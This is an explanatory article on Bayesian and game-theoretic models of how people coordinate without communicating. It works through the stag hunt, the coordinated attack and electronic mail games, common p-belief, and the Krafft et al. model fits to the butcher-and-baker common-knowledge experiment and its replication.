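# Bayesian models of how people coordinate without communicating when payoffs or states are uncertain

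## The games and the Bayesian tools used to model them

A Bayesian model of coordination describes how people choose when each wants to match another's choice, they cannot talk first, and some of them may not know the facts that determine the payoffs. The model assigns each player probabilities over those facts and over what the other player believes and will do. Researchers derive a choice from these probabilities and compare it with what people do in experiments. Game theorists and computer scientists developed much of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, and psychologists later used it as a source of hypotheses about how people think.

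### The stag hunt and the risk threshold

The basic game, the stag hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters must each decide, alone, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, while either can catch a hare alone, but a hare is worth less. In *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, Jansson and Eriksson (2015) had Swedish students play this game for money. Each player earned 150 kronor if both chose stag, nothing for choosing stag alone, and 100 kronor for choosing hare, whatever the partner did.

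Stag is the risky action here because it pays most only if the partner also chooses it, while hare is safe because it pays the same whatever the partner does. The game has two equilibria, or outcomes from which neither player would gain by switching alone. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both to hunt stag, which pays everyone most. The risk-dominant equilibrium is for both to hunt hare, because a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either action expects 75 kronor from stag but is certain of 100 from hare.

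These hunters know what everything is worth and doubt only each other. Game theorists call that strategic uncertainty. Often there is fundamental uncertainty as well, which is doubt about the world state, the fact that sets the payoffs: whether there is a stag in the forest today, say. A player may get a signal about the state, such as fresh tracks, and may wonder whether the partner saw them too. When the partners have also made no prior agreement and may know nothing about each other, they face a problem of ad hoc coordination. Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, write the payoffs of such a game with four numbers, where a > c > max(b, d):

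| One player's choice and the world state | Partner takes risky action | Partner takes safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, favourable state | a | b |
| Risky action, unfavourable state | d | b |
| Safe action, either state | c | c |

Take a player who is sure that the state is favourable and who gives probability q to the partner's taking the risky action. The risky action then pays qa + (1 − q)b on average, and the safe action pays c. So the risky action is worth taking when

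qa + (1 − q)b ≥ c, or q ≥ (c − b)/(a − b) = p*.

The risk threshold, p*, is the safe payoff minus the failure payoff, divided by the success payoff minus the failure payoff. For the Swedish stag hunt, it is (100 − 0)/(150 − 0), or two thirds.

If the player is also unsure of the state, q becomes the probability that the state is favourable *and* the partner takes the risk. The inequality is unchanged if all failures pay the same (d = b). Otherwise, the threshold falls by s(d − b)/(a − b), where s is the probability that the state is unfavourable and both players take the risk. The threshold is harder to meet because both conditions must hold. A hunter who is 80% sure of the stag and, independently, 80% sure of the partner is only 64% sure of success, and at a threshold of two thirds should go for the hare.

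The value of q depends on what the partner expects the first player to do, because the partner is making the same calculation. Jansson and Eriksson tested whether people take this into account. They used a questionnaire to sort 234 players into "high trusters" and "low trusters", then told them some of the labels. The labels did not affect payoffs, but players chose stag 58% of the time with a partner they knew to be a high truster and 31% with a low truster. Players also responded to what their partner knew about them. When a player's own label was common knowledge, high trusters chose stag 52% of the time and low trusters 31%. This second gap might reflect real differences in trust, so the researchers repeated the experiment with labels that players knew were random, and the labels still predicted choices.

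When both players knew both labels and both were high trusters, 61% chose stag. This is slightly below the two-thirds threshold, so a player who predicted the partner's behaviour correctly and cared only about average earnings would have chosen hare. The shortfall is small, and the players had no feedback from which to learn the true rate, but many of them were evidently either too hopeful about their partners or using some rule other than maximising average earnings.

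### The four parts of a player model

A Bayesian model of a player needs a prior, an account of what each player observes, beliefs about the partner, and a choice rule. The prior assigns a probability to each possible state. A state includes what each player has seen as well as the payoffs, so "there is a stag, and only one hunter has seen the tracks" and "there is a stag, and both have seen them" are different states. A player's information partition groups together the states that the player cannot tell apart from what they observe. After receiving a signal, the player drops the states it rules out and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

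Beliefs about the partner can come from the same prior, together with some assumption about how the partner acts on a given signal. They can also come from watching the partner. Suppose a partner is either bold, taking the risky action 90% of the time, or cautious, taking it 30% of the time, and that a player starts with even odds on the two types. The chance of a risky choice is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Now the player sees the partner take the risk once. By Bayes' rule,

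P(bold | risky choice) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.6 = 0.75,

and the predicted chance of another risky choice rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. (That the two figures agree is an accident of the numbers.) If the payoffs are a = 10, b = 0 and c = 7, so that p* = 0.7, one observation has carried the player over the threshold.

A safe choice would have been stronger evidence of the partner's type. A cautious partner is seven times as likely as a bold one to choose the safe option, whereas a bold partner is only three times as likely as a cautious one to choose the risky option. After a single safe choice, the predicted chance of a risky choice therefore drops to 0.375. However many risky choices the player observes, the prediction cannot exceed 0.9, the rate at which the boldest type in the model takes the risk. In a game with a threshold of 0.95, this player would therefore never take the risk,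 whatever the partner's history.

The choice rule turns the prediction into behaviour. A maximiser takes the safe action at 0.6, because the risky one pays 6 on average against 7, and takes the risky action at 0.75, where it pays 7.5. Someone who matches probabilities chooses an option as often as they believe it to be the best one, and so takes the risk 60% of the time before the observation and 75% after it. That wastes money, though Krafft and colleagues note a defence of it: a person who decides by drawing a few samples from their own beliefs, because each sample costs effort, will behave in roughly this way. A softmax rule lets the size of the stakes matter. With U for the average payoff of each action,

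P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U_risky − U_safe))),

where λ measures how sharply the player responds to the difference. At λ = 0 the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows the rule approaches maximisation. With λ = 1 the example gives a 27% chance of the risky action before the observation and 62% after. The three rules share every belief and still predict quite different data, so a bad fit may be the fault of the choice rule and leave the account of belief untouched.

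The bold and cautious types take the risk at fixed rates, regardless of what they expect the player watching them to do, so they don't represent a partner who reasons about the player in turn. Such a partner is harder to model, and the standard example is military.

### The coordinated attack and the electronic mail game

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, retell a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals, A and B, can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. A sends word to attack at dawn. He will not attack unless he knows that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B knows that A is waiting for the confirmation,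 so B will not attack unless he knows that it arrived, and so on.

No number of confirmations is enough, which can be proved by induction on the number of messages that get through. If none get through, B has heard of no plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now suppose that k messages are never enough but some plan works with k + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Because the plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must attack even if that message never reaches him. The plan would then work with only k messages, which contradicts the assumption.

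The coordinated attack paradox arises when two generals, A and B, need a guarantee that neither will attack alone. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin 1996) replaces that guarantee with probabilities. The enemy is ready for an attack with probability δ and off guard otherwise, and only A learns which. Each messenger goes missing with probability ε. Victory is worth 1, a failed attack −M, and staying put 0. If the generals follow orders and ε is small, the paradox disappears. A can be ordered to attack whenever the enemy is off guard, and B to attack if he has received at least one message. They then attack together with probability 1 − ε whenever the enemy is off guard.

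The problem returns when each general decides for himself after the messages have travelled. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this version in 1989 as the electronic mail game, with e-mails in place of messengers. If the enemy is off guard, A sends a message. Each message that arrives triggers a confirmation, and the exchange continues until one is lost. In the payoff table, a = 1, b = d = −M and c = 0, so p* = M/(M + 1). Let M = 4, so that the threshold p* is 0.8, and let ε = 0.01 and δ > ε. The argument then proceeds one message at a time.

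1. If the enemy is ready, A knows it and stays put.
2. If B has heard nothing, a ready enemy is a likelier explanation than a lost message. His chance of a successful attack is below one half, so he stays put.
3. Suppose A has sent a message and had no reply. Either it went missing (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The probability that B heard nothing is therefore 1/(2 − ε), about 0.503, and by step 2 B then stays put. A has at most a 0.497 chance of company, needs 0.8, and stays put.
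4. Suppose B has received the message and confirmed it, but heard no more. The same arithmetic applies to his confirmation, and he stays put as well.

The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. A general waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely than not that his own last message was lost. Even after fifty messages have arrived, neither general attacks in equilibrium, even though both know that the enemy is off guard, both know that both know, and so on for dozens of levels.

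Coordination unravels because the generals expect confirmations. A's messenger is 99% reliable, so if no reply were due, A would be 99% sure that B had the news. When a reply is due and doesn't arrive, his confidence falls below one half. Morris and Shin show that the generals do better if A sends a single message and B sends nothing back. A then attacks because his confidence is 0.99, well above the threshold of 0.8, B attacks if he hears from A, and neither has reason to deviate as long as ε is less than 1/(M + 1). The unravelling also requires a threshold of about one half or more. With a threshold of 0.4, A's confidence of 0.497 in step 3 would be enough for him to attack.

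### Shared and common knowledge

The generals' trouble is that they can reach many levels of knowledge but not all of them. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) defines a fact as private knowledge in a group if at least one member knows it. The fact is shared knowledge to depth one if everyone knows it, to depth two if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and to depth n if there are n such levels. It is common knowledge if it is shared to every depth. Halpern and Moses write Eφ for "everyone knows φ", so E²φ = E(Eφ), and common knowledge of φ is the conjunction of Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and so on.

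Private messages deepen shared knowledge slowly. Bolander and colleagues imagine two hikers, Agnes and Bertram, on separate paths up a mountain, who must end the day at the same place because each carries half of the camping gear. Both see a storm coming, which gives them shared knowledge to depth one. Bertram texts Agnes to meet at the base, and she confirms. Now each knows that the other knows, which is depth two. For depth three, Agnes must know that Bertram knows that she knows, which takes another confirmation from him.

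A public announcement can create common knowledge in one step. In an old puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows. Their father then announces to both of them that at least one child is muddy. Both already knew this, but now it is common knowledge. When he asks whether they can prove that they are muddy, both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each realizes that the other would have said yes the first time on seeing a clean forehead. They could not have worked this out if he had told each of them privately.

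### Common p-belief

Knowledge requires certainty, but people usually have only good evidence, and a risk threshold of 0.8 can be met without certainty. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced the graded notion that game theorists now use. An event is a set of states. A player p-believes an event if the player assigns it probability at least p given their information. The event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

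As it stands the definition is an infinite list. The theorem of Monderer and Samet replaces the list with a check on a single event. Call an event p-evident if every player p-believes it whenever it occurs. Then an event E is common p-belief at a state exactly when that state belongs to some p-evident event during which everyone p-believes E. In symbols, with Bᵖ(E) for the set of states at which every player p-believes E:

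An event E is common p-belief at a state ω if and only if there is an event F with ω ∈ F, F ⊆ Bᵖ(F) and F ⊆ Bᵖ(E).

The father's announcement is such an F, because whenever he makes it, everyone present believes that he has made it and believes what he announced.

Kajii and Morris (1997) give a short proof in *Common p-Belief*. Suppose there is such an F. Since F implies that everyone p-believes E, anyone who p-believes F also p-believes that everyone p-believes E. Everyone p-believes F whenever it occurs, so the second level of the list holds throughout F, and the same step gives the third level and every later one. For the other direction, let F be the set of all states at which the whole list holds. The levels of the list form a shrinking sequence of events, and because probabilities are continuous along such a sequence, F is itself p-evident.

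*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives a small example in which belief in an event fails at the third level. There are six equally likely states. Player 1 can tell them apart, except that state 1 looks like state 2 and state 5 looks like state 6. Player 2 learns only whether the state is in {1, 3, 4} or in {2, 5, 6}. Let E be the event {1, 2, 3}, and say that a player 0.6-believes an event if they give it a probability of at least 0.6. Suppose the true state is 3. Player 1 is certain of E and player 2 gives it two thirds, so both 0.6-believe it. States 1 and 3 are the only states in which both do. In state 3, both also 0.6-believe that the state is in {1, 3}, with probabilities of 1 and two thirds. This second level fails in state 1, because player 1 cannot rule out state 2 and gives {1, 3} only one half. The second level therefore holds only in state 3, which player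 2 cannot distinguish from states 1 and 4 and so gives a probability of one third. The third level fails, and E is not common 0.6-belief in any state.

If p is lowered to 0.5, the event {1, 3} becomes p-evident, both players 0.5-believe E throughout it, and E becomes common 0.5-belief in both states. This is the largest p for which that holds. A player who cannot tell exactly which state has occurred may not know this largest value. To predict people's behavior from the theory, Krafft and colleagues therefore compute a value that depends only on what the player has observed, namely the largest p for which the player p-believes that there is common p-belief in E. Their algorithm works for any finite set of states.

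Morris uses the same example to distinguish common p-belief from a similar-sounding chain in which player 1 believes that player 2 believes that player 1 believes E, and so on. At p = 0.6, this chain holds at every level in state 3. The two notions differ because a person can assign probability 0.6 to each of two claims without assigning 0.6 to both being true, and common p-belief requires a belief about both players at once at every level.

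Under the one-message plan, let F be the event that A's message was sent and arrived. When F occurs, B is certain of it, A assigns it probability 0.99, and both know that the enemy is off guard, so they have common 0.99-belief that the enemy is off guard. Under endless confirmations, with p at one half or above, each further level of belief requires one more delivered message, so there is no state in which they have common p-belief that the enemy is off guard. Morris and Shin point out that if each general attacks exactly when there is common p*-belief that the enemy is off guard, neither has reason to do otherwise, so attacking together under this rule is an equilibrium. Staying put in every state is also an equilibrium. A model that predicts people take the risk whenever common p*-belief permits it therefore also assumes something about how they choose between the two equilibria.

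The pattern of messages matters more when the threshold p is at least one half. Morris and Shin report that if players share a prior, an event has probability 1 − δ, and p is less than one half, then the event is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), however information reaches the players. For δ = 0.02 and p = 0.4, this lower bound is 0.94. There is no such bound when p is one half or more. In the example of the confirming generals, the enemy can be almost certainly off guard without this ever being common p-belief.

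The reassuring results also assume that players have finitely many actions. Morris and Shin place two people on a long street with a bar at one end, which is better in dry weather, and a restaurant at the other, which is better in wet weather. Both want above all to stand at the same spot. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with probability ε. Each does best to stand at a weighted average of the other's dry-weather and wet-weather spots, with weight 1 − ε on the spot that matches their own information and ε on the other. The distance between each person's two spots is therefore 1 − 2ε times the distance between the other's. This can hold for both people only if both distances are zero, so they must ignore the weather however good the forecast is, even though there is common (1 − ε)-belief about the weather. Most experiments avoid this problem because they offer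 only two actions.

### Level-k reasoning

Krafft and colleagues concede that it seems implausible for people to hold an infinite hierarchy of beliefs in mind. Bolander and colleagues review research suggesting that adults may reliably manage about four orders of belief. The theorem offers one way around this problem, since a person could recognise a p-evident event without working through the hierarchy. The main alternative supposes that people do work through it but stop early.

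In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, and a player at any higher level k makes the best response to a partner at level k − 1. In the version that Krafft and colleagues test, a level-0 player takes the risky action if the probability of the favourable state exceeds the threshold p*, as though the partner were sure to take it too.

With the numbers above, the model predicts that the confirming generals attack in cases where the equilibrium analysis predicts no attack. At level 0, A attacks as soon as he learns that the enemy is off guard, and B attacks as soon as he has one message. At level 1, A expects B to need one message, so he waits for a confirmation, while B still attacks on the first message because he expects A to attack without waiting. At level 2, B expects A to wait for a confirmation, so he waits for a second message. At each further level, one of the two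 generals needs one more delivery before he attacks. For any finite k, both generals attack after enough deliveries, because the induction that rules out an attack in equilibrium stops after k steps.

In a level-k model, the researcher has to choose the level-0 rule, and the predictions often depend heavily on that rule. The researcher also usually estimates k from the same players' choices that the model is meant to explain.

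## The butcher and baker experiment and its common p-belief model

Equilibrium analysis predicts that the generals in the electronic mail game will not attack however many messages arrive, while level-k reasoning predicts that they will attack after enough messages. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker, 2014) reports data that bear on this difference. Its experiments gave players the same good news at several levels of shared knowledge and measured how many risked trying to coordinate.

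### A market with a messenger and a loudspeaker

The researchers ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes the game, which participants played online in pairs, one as a butcher and the other as a baker. Each can earn a fixed profit alone, the butcher by selling chicken wings and the baker by selling dinner rolls, or they can make hot dogs together, which takes both of them. The price of hot dogs varies from day to day, so working together pays more than working alone on some days and less on others.

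In the payoff condition that Krafft and colleagues later modelled, a merchant who works alone earns 1. If both merchants prepare for hot dogs, each earns 1.1 when the price is good and 0.4 when it is bad. A merchant who prepares for hot dogs while the other works alone earns nothing. Preparing for hot dogs on a good day therefore risks the safe profit of 1 to gain only 0.1 more, and the risk threshold is p* = (1 − 0)/(1.1 − 0), or about 0.91.

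Every participant learned that the price was good, so none had fundamental uncertainty. The conditions differed in what participants heard about their partner. For a participant playing the baker, the conditions were as follows.

| Condition | What the baker hears | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The messenger has given her the price. He has not seen the butcher today and cannot say what the butcher knows. | She does not know whether the butcher knows the price. |
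| Secondary | The messenger has already given the butcher the price, but forgot to mention that he was going on to the baker. | The butcher does not know that she knows. |
| Tertiary | The messenger is about to give the butcher the price and tell him that she has it too. He will not mention that she has heard about this visit. | The butcher does not know that she knows that he knows. |
| Common | A loudspeaker has broadcast the price. | Nothing. |

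In the terms of the previous section, the good price is shared knowledge to depth one in the secondary condition and to depth two in the tertiary condition. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that about 15% of people tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, about 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge. In a 2016 address, Pinker gave the figures as about 10% with private knowledge, just under half in each of the two shared-knowledge conditions and about 90% with common knowledge, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

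The share rises by about 35 points when the baker learns that the butcher has the price, hardly changes when she learns that he also knows that she has it, and rises by about another 35 points when the news comes over the loudspeaker. Bolander and colleagues take the middle result to suggest that people have trouble telling one order of shared knowledge from another. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people represent common knowledge as a distinct category that licenses them to coordinate. The data show that people treat the loudspeaker differently from the messenger, but not whether they do so by thinking about each other's beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) concede in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that a public event could trigger the urge to coordinate directly, without such reasoning.

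The loudspeaker result is also odd because common knowledge made coordination possible as an equilibrium, but slightly too few people took part for it to pay more than working alone. In that condition both merchants are in the same position, so a baker can expect a butcher to behave as other participants do. If 85% of them make hot dogs, joining in pays 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935 on average, less than the 1 she gets for dinner rolls. Even at Pinker's 90% it pays 0.99. At these payoffs, a player who predicted the others correctly and cared only about average earnings would work alone in all four conditions.

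### Turning the story into states

Krafft and colleagues asked whether a single quantity could explain the whole pattern. That quantity is the strongest common p-belief in a good price that the participant's own information supports. To compute it, they needed a prior over everything that might have happened in the town, including events the participant knows did not happen but the partner may still think possible. The story does not give such a prior, so they wrote two small random processes to stand in for it.

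In the messenger process, the price is good with probability δ, set at 0.25. The messenger may visit a first merchant and then a second, and he tosses a fair coin to decide on each visit. If he visits the first, he gives the price and tosses another coin to decide whether to describe his plans too, including whether he will visit the second merchant and what he will say there about the first. If he visits the second, he gives the price, says whether he has visited the first, and tosses a coin to decide whether to add that he did or did not describe his plans to the first. Each merchant therefore gets no news, only the price, or the full account. With three possibilities for each merchant and two possible prices, there are eighteen possible states.

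In the simpler loudspeaker process, the price is good with probability δ, and a fair coin flip determines whether the loudspeaker broadcasts the price to both merchants or stays silent.

The fair coins represent the partner's ignorance. Where the experiment's text says that the butcher "is not aware" of something, Krafft and colleagues assume that he could have been aware of it, and that he gives it a probability of one half because he has no reason to favor either possibility. This seems a natural default, but the model's predictions depend on the coins, which the participants never read about.

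Each condition then corresponds to one state:

- In the private condition, the baker is the first merchant and has the full account, which includes the fact that the messenger will not visit the butcher.
- In the secondary condition, the butcher is the first merchant and has the price only. The baker is the second and has the full account.
- In the tertiary condition, the baker is the first merchant and has the full account. The butcher is the second and has the price only.
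- In the common condition, the price is good and the loudspeaker has broadcast it.

In all four cases, the baker knows which state has occurred. Any doubt in her calculation is doubt she attributes to the butcher, or doubt she thinks he attributes to her.

### Removing states until the event is evident

By Monderer and Samet's theorem, there is common p-belief in a good price at a state if the state belongs to a p-evident event in which both merchants p-believe that the price is good. The difficulty is finding such an event. Eighteen states have 2¹⁸, or 262,144, subsets, and checking every subset would soon become impractical as the number of states grew.

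The algorithm of Krafft and colleagues starts with the set of all states and removes states from it. It computes a candidate event's evidence level, which is the lowest probability that either merchant, in any state of the event, gives to the event or to a good price. It then removes each state in which either merchant gives one of these a probability no higher than that level. Removals can lower other probabilities, so it rechecks the remaining states until no more need to be removed. The states left form a smaller event with a higher evidence level, and the process repeats. With δ = 0.25, the messenger process takes four rounds.

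1. Start with all eighteen states. In some of them a merchant knows that the price is bad and gives a good price probability 0, so the evidence level is 0.
2. Remove those states. Ten remain: the nine with a good price, and the one in which the price is bad but neither merchant has any news. A merchant without news gives a good price 0.25, and gives the ten states together 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The lower number counts, so the evidence level is 0.25.
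3. Remove every state in which a merchant has no news. Four remain, all with a good price that both merchants know. The weakest belief is that of a first merchant who has the price only and thinks it an even bet that the messenger will go on to the second. The evidence level is 0.5.
4. Remove the two states in which the first merchant has the price only. A second merchant with the price only cannot tell whether the first has the full account, so he now gives the remaining event one half, and that state has to go as well. The state that remains is the one in which both merchants have the full account. Its evidence level is 1.

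Krafft and colleagues report the same four levels for this state space. Each prediction comes from the last event that the baker's information allows. The algorithm removes the private state in round 3, which gives 0.25, and the secondary and tertiary states in round 4, which gives 0.5 for each. For the loudspeaker, it removes the bad-price broadcast and then the silent states, leaving only the state in which both merchants have heard good news, which gives 1.

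The shortcut is safe for two reasons. First, if two events are p-evident and both merchants p-believe in a good price throughout each, then their union has the same properties, because a merchant who assigns an event probability p assigns at least p to any event that contains it. Each p therefore has a single largest event with these properties, and the largest event for a higher p lies inside the one for a lower p. Second, a state that fails the test inside a large event also fails it inside any smaller event within it, so the algorithm never discards a state that it will need later.

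The baker could also run the algorithm herself without knowing the true state, because it uses only what she has observed, although no one suggests that participants worked through it step by step. If she cannot rule out a p-evident event, the event contains a state that she cannot distinguish from the true one. She would give the event probability at least p in that state, and she has the same information in the true state, so she gives it probability at least p there too. Her belief in the event is therefore either 0 or at least p.

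### Four rules for turning beliefs into choices

Krafft and colleagues compared two rules that use common p-belief with two that use a fixed number of steps of reasoning.

Under *rational p-belief*, a player makes hot dogs if the computed value exceeds p*. As with the generals, this rule is an equilibrium, because a baker whose value exceeds p* assigns a probability of at least p* to an event in which the butcher's value exceeds it too. The proof requires that news of a good price is always certain, and that p* exceeds the prior probability of a good price, since otherwise a merchant with no news might make hot dogs. Both conditions hold here. The computed values in the messenger conditions are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, all below the p* of 0.91, so the rule predicts that nobody makes hot dogs in those conditions. It predicts that everybody does in the common condition.

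Under *matched p-belief*, the player makes hot dogs with a probability equal to the computed value. The rule adapts probability matching, which psychologists have observed in many kinds of decision. Krafft and colleagues defend it with a sampling argument from a 2014 paper by Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum. In the baker's case, a sample is one imagined day consistent with her beliefs. She sees whether the butcher makes hot dogs that day and does what would be best on it. If he makes them on half of the days she might imagine, she makes them half of the time.

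*Iterated maximisation* is the level-k model from the previous section. *Iterated matching* replaces the best response at each level with matching. A level-0 player takes the risk with a probability equal to their belief that the price is good. For a level-k player, the probability is that belief multiplied by the probability that a level-(k − 1) partner would take the risk, averaged over what the partner might know. Krafft and colleagues tried every k from 0 to 5 and found the best fit at k = 1 for maximisation and k = 3 for matching.

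Two conditions illustrate the last rule. In the secondary condition, the butcher knows only the price. At level 2, he thinks the baker is equally likely to have no news or to know everything she needs. He expects her to take the risk with probability 0.0625 in the first case and with certainty in the second, so he takes it with the average probability, 0.53. A level-3 baker takes it with the same probability. In the tertiary condition, the level-2 butcher is sure that the baker knows the price, but thinks she is equally likely to know only that or to have the full account. He expects her to take the risk with probability 0.625 in the first case and with certainty in the second, so he takes it with probability 0.81.

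The table compares the four rules with the rounded shares that Thomas gave.

| Condition | People taking the risk | Rational p-belief | Matched p-belief | Iterated maximisation, k = 1 | Iterated matching, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 15% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 2% |
| Secondary | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| Tertiary | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 81% |
| Common | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
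| Mean squared error | | 0.136 | 0.008 | 0.136 | 0.034 |

Errors of 0.008, 0.034 and 0.136 correspond to typical misses of 9, 19 and 37 percentage points. These errors come from rounded shares, but their order agrees with what Krafft and colleagues found in the data for their chosen payoff condition. Matched p-belief has the lowest error there, iterated matching is a competitive second, and the two maximising rules make predictions that are too extreme.

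Some of the distances in the table are sensitive to small changes in the shares. If the middle shares are exactly one half, iterated maximisation fits equally badly at k = 1, 2 and 3. At k = 2 it predicts the risky action in the tertiary condition but not in the secondary one, and from k = 3 it makes the same predictions as the rational rule. Iterated matching fits the rounded shares better at k = 5, with an error of 0.020, than at k = 3. Krafft and colleagues found that k = 3 fit best, which suggests that the middle shares in their data were somewhat above one half.

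### Why the two middle conditions come out equal

The two middle conditions, secondary and tertiary, both involve a doubt of one half, but at different levels. In the secondary condition, the butcher assigns a probability of only one half to the baker knowing the price. In the tertiary condition, he is sure that she knows it, but assigns a probability of only one half to her knowing that he knows. Common p-belief requires every level of belief to reach p, so the weakest level determines the largest possible p. A doubt of one half therefore lowers that p by the same amount whether it occurs at the second level or the third.

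The iterated rules treat depth differently. In iterated matching, the tertiary butcher doubts whether the baker has a doubt, and averaging makes his doubt smaller because she may well take the risk even if she has one. The rule therefore predicts a share 28 points higher in the tertiary condition than in the secondary one at k = 3. It predicts equal shares at k = 0 and k = 1, but only because both are 100%. Krafft and colleagues found no version of iterated reasoning that made the middle conditions equal and still predicted the other two well, and they regard this as their strongest evidence for matched p-belief. In informal checks, changing what the level-0 player does in iterated maximisation did not alter their conclusions.

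However, this equality depends on the coins' probabilities. Suppose the messenger visits the second merchant with probability r and describes his plans to the first with probability t, and that both exceed δ. The same algorithm then gives r in the secondary condition and the larger of r and t in the tertiary condition. With r = 0.5 and t = 0.8, the predictions are 50% and 80%, about as far apart as those of iterated matching. The model therefore predicts that people will treat the second and third levels alike only when they think a partner is no more likely to hear about the messenger's plans than to get a visit.

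Simpler explanations could also account for the equality. People may sort situations into private, shared and common, and take the risk at some fixed rate for each, which is close to what Thomas and colleagues proposed. Or they may lose track of a message about what the butcher knows about what the baker knows, and guess, which would produce a share near one half. These accounts predict the same four numbers as matched p-belief, but the predictions would differ if the messenger said how often his errands succeed. If he reached the butcher nine times out of ten and both merchants knew it, matched p-belief should put the corresponding share near 90%, while a player who registers only that the news is "shared" should not respond to the success rate.

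That kind of message would at least be explicit, like the messages in the original experiments. Bolander and colleagues point out that participants read a description of who knew what and did not have to deduce it. The experiments therefore show that people can use the difference between shared and common knowledge when they are told who knows what.

### How much of the fit was chosen

The comparison uses four data points, and the researchers set aside no data to test the models they chose. Krafft and colleagues therefore call their results only suggestive. The fit also guided two of their modelling decisions.

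The model's fit depends on the value of δ. Krafft and colleagues considered 0.5, the neutral choice by the same reasoning that led them to use fair coins everywhere else, but preferred 0.25 because it fitted better. With δ = 0.5, a merchant who has no news already assigns probability 0.5 to a good price, so the second round of the algorithm ends with an evidence level of 0.5. The third round then removes every state except the one in which both merchants have the full account. The private, secondary and tertiary conditions all get a value of 0.5. On the rounded shares, the error of matched p-belief rises from 0.008 with δ = 0.25 to 0.036 with δ = 0.5, while iterated matching with δ = 0.5 has an error as low as 0.018, at k = 5.

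More generally, the model predicts that the share of people who take the risk will be δ in the private condition and the larger of 0.5 and δ in each of the middle conditions. When δ is below one half, it affects only the private condition, so a researcher who sees 15% of people take the risk with private knowledge can match that result by setting δ to 0.15. The model adds only an explanation for that result, which is that people rarely expect hot dogs to sell well. One could test this explanation by telling participants how often the price is good. If it is good on four days out of five, the share should rise to 80% in all three messenger conditions.

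The other decision is how to read the private condition, in which the messenger says that he has not seen the butcher today and cannot tell the baker anything about what the butcher knows. Krafft and colleagues considered that he might be announcing that he will not visit the butcher, or might merely be unhelpful about his plans. They adopted the first reading, again noting that it fits better. On the second reading, the baker is a first merchant who has only the price. She cannot rule out the states that survive round 3, in which the butcher also gets the news, and the prediction becomes 0.5 for any δ no greater than one half. The model would then make the same prediction for the private condition as for the other two messenger conditions, and the data clearly rule that out.

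The second reading seems at least as close to the text, in which the baker doesn't know what the butcher knows. But people who hear that a messenger has not yet seen someone may reasonably infer that the person has no news, and we would expect the 15% result if most participants drew that inference. Participants could easily have been asked whether they did.

The figure for the common condition is hardly a test either. The loudspeaker process leaves both merchants certain about the price and about each other, so all four rules predict 100% and miss by the same 15 points. Apart from what the researchers built in, then, the fit is mostly that the shares in the two middle conditions are about equal and near one half.

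Matched p-belief also has a theoretical difficulty, because its players do not all match the actual chance of success. In the secondary condition, the model predicts that the butcher, who knows only the price, takes the risk with probability 0.5. But he thinks the baker is equally likely to have no news, in which case she takes the risk with probability 0.25, or some news, in which case she takes it with probability 0.5. His chance of a willing partner is the average, 0.375, and a strict matcher would take the risk with that probability. The baker would then have to lower her probability to match, and so on. If the players keep adjusting until all their rates agree, the rates in all three messenger conditions fall to zero. The same unravelling occurs in the electronic mail game, and iterated matching also leads to zero as k grows without limit. Matched p-belief avoids this unravelling by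 having players match the strength of a common belief. The sampling argument concerns a player's belief that an action is best, so it supports the rule only loosely.

### A replication

A later data set can be used to check the model because the data were not available when Krafft and colleagues chose δ. FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, reports a 2019 replication by Peters and colleagues with 247 participants, after 345 others were excluded. The share choosing to work together was 39% with private knowledge, 43% with secondary, 55% with tertiary and 70% with common knowledge. The differences were statistically significant (χ²(3) = 14.44, p = 0.002), and the atlas rates the replication a success because the share rose with each level of knowledge.

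The replication supports the original finding more than it supports the model. With δ = 0.25, matched p-belief has a mean squared error of 0.029 on these shares. It still beats the other three rules as fitted to the original data, since iterated matching at k = 3 has an error of 0.076 and both maximising rules have errors of 0.18 or above. But predicting 50% in every condition gives an error of 0.015, about half that of matched p-belief. The model's main problem is the common condition, where it predicts that no one will work alone, but three people in ten did.

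The two middle shares differ by 12 points, in the direction that iterated matching predicts. If the four groups were roughly equal in size, each had about sixty people, and a difference this large could easily be due to chance. The replication neither confirms nor overturns the equality that Krafft and colleagues rely on most.

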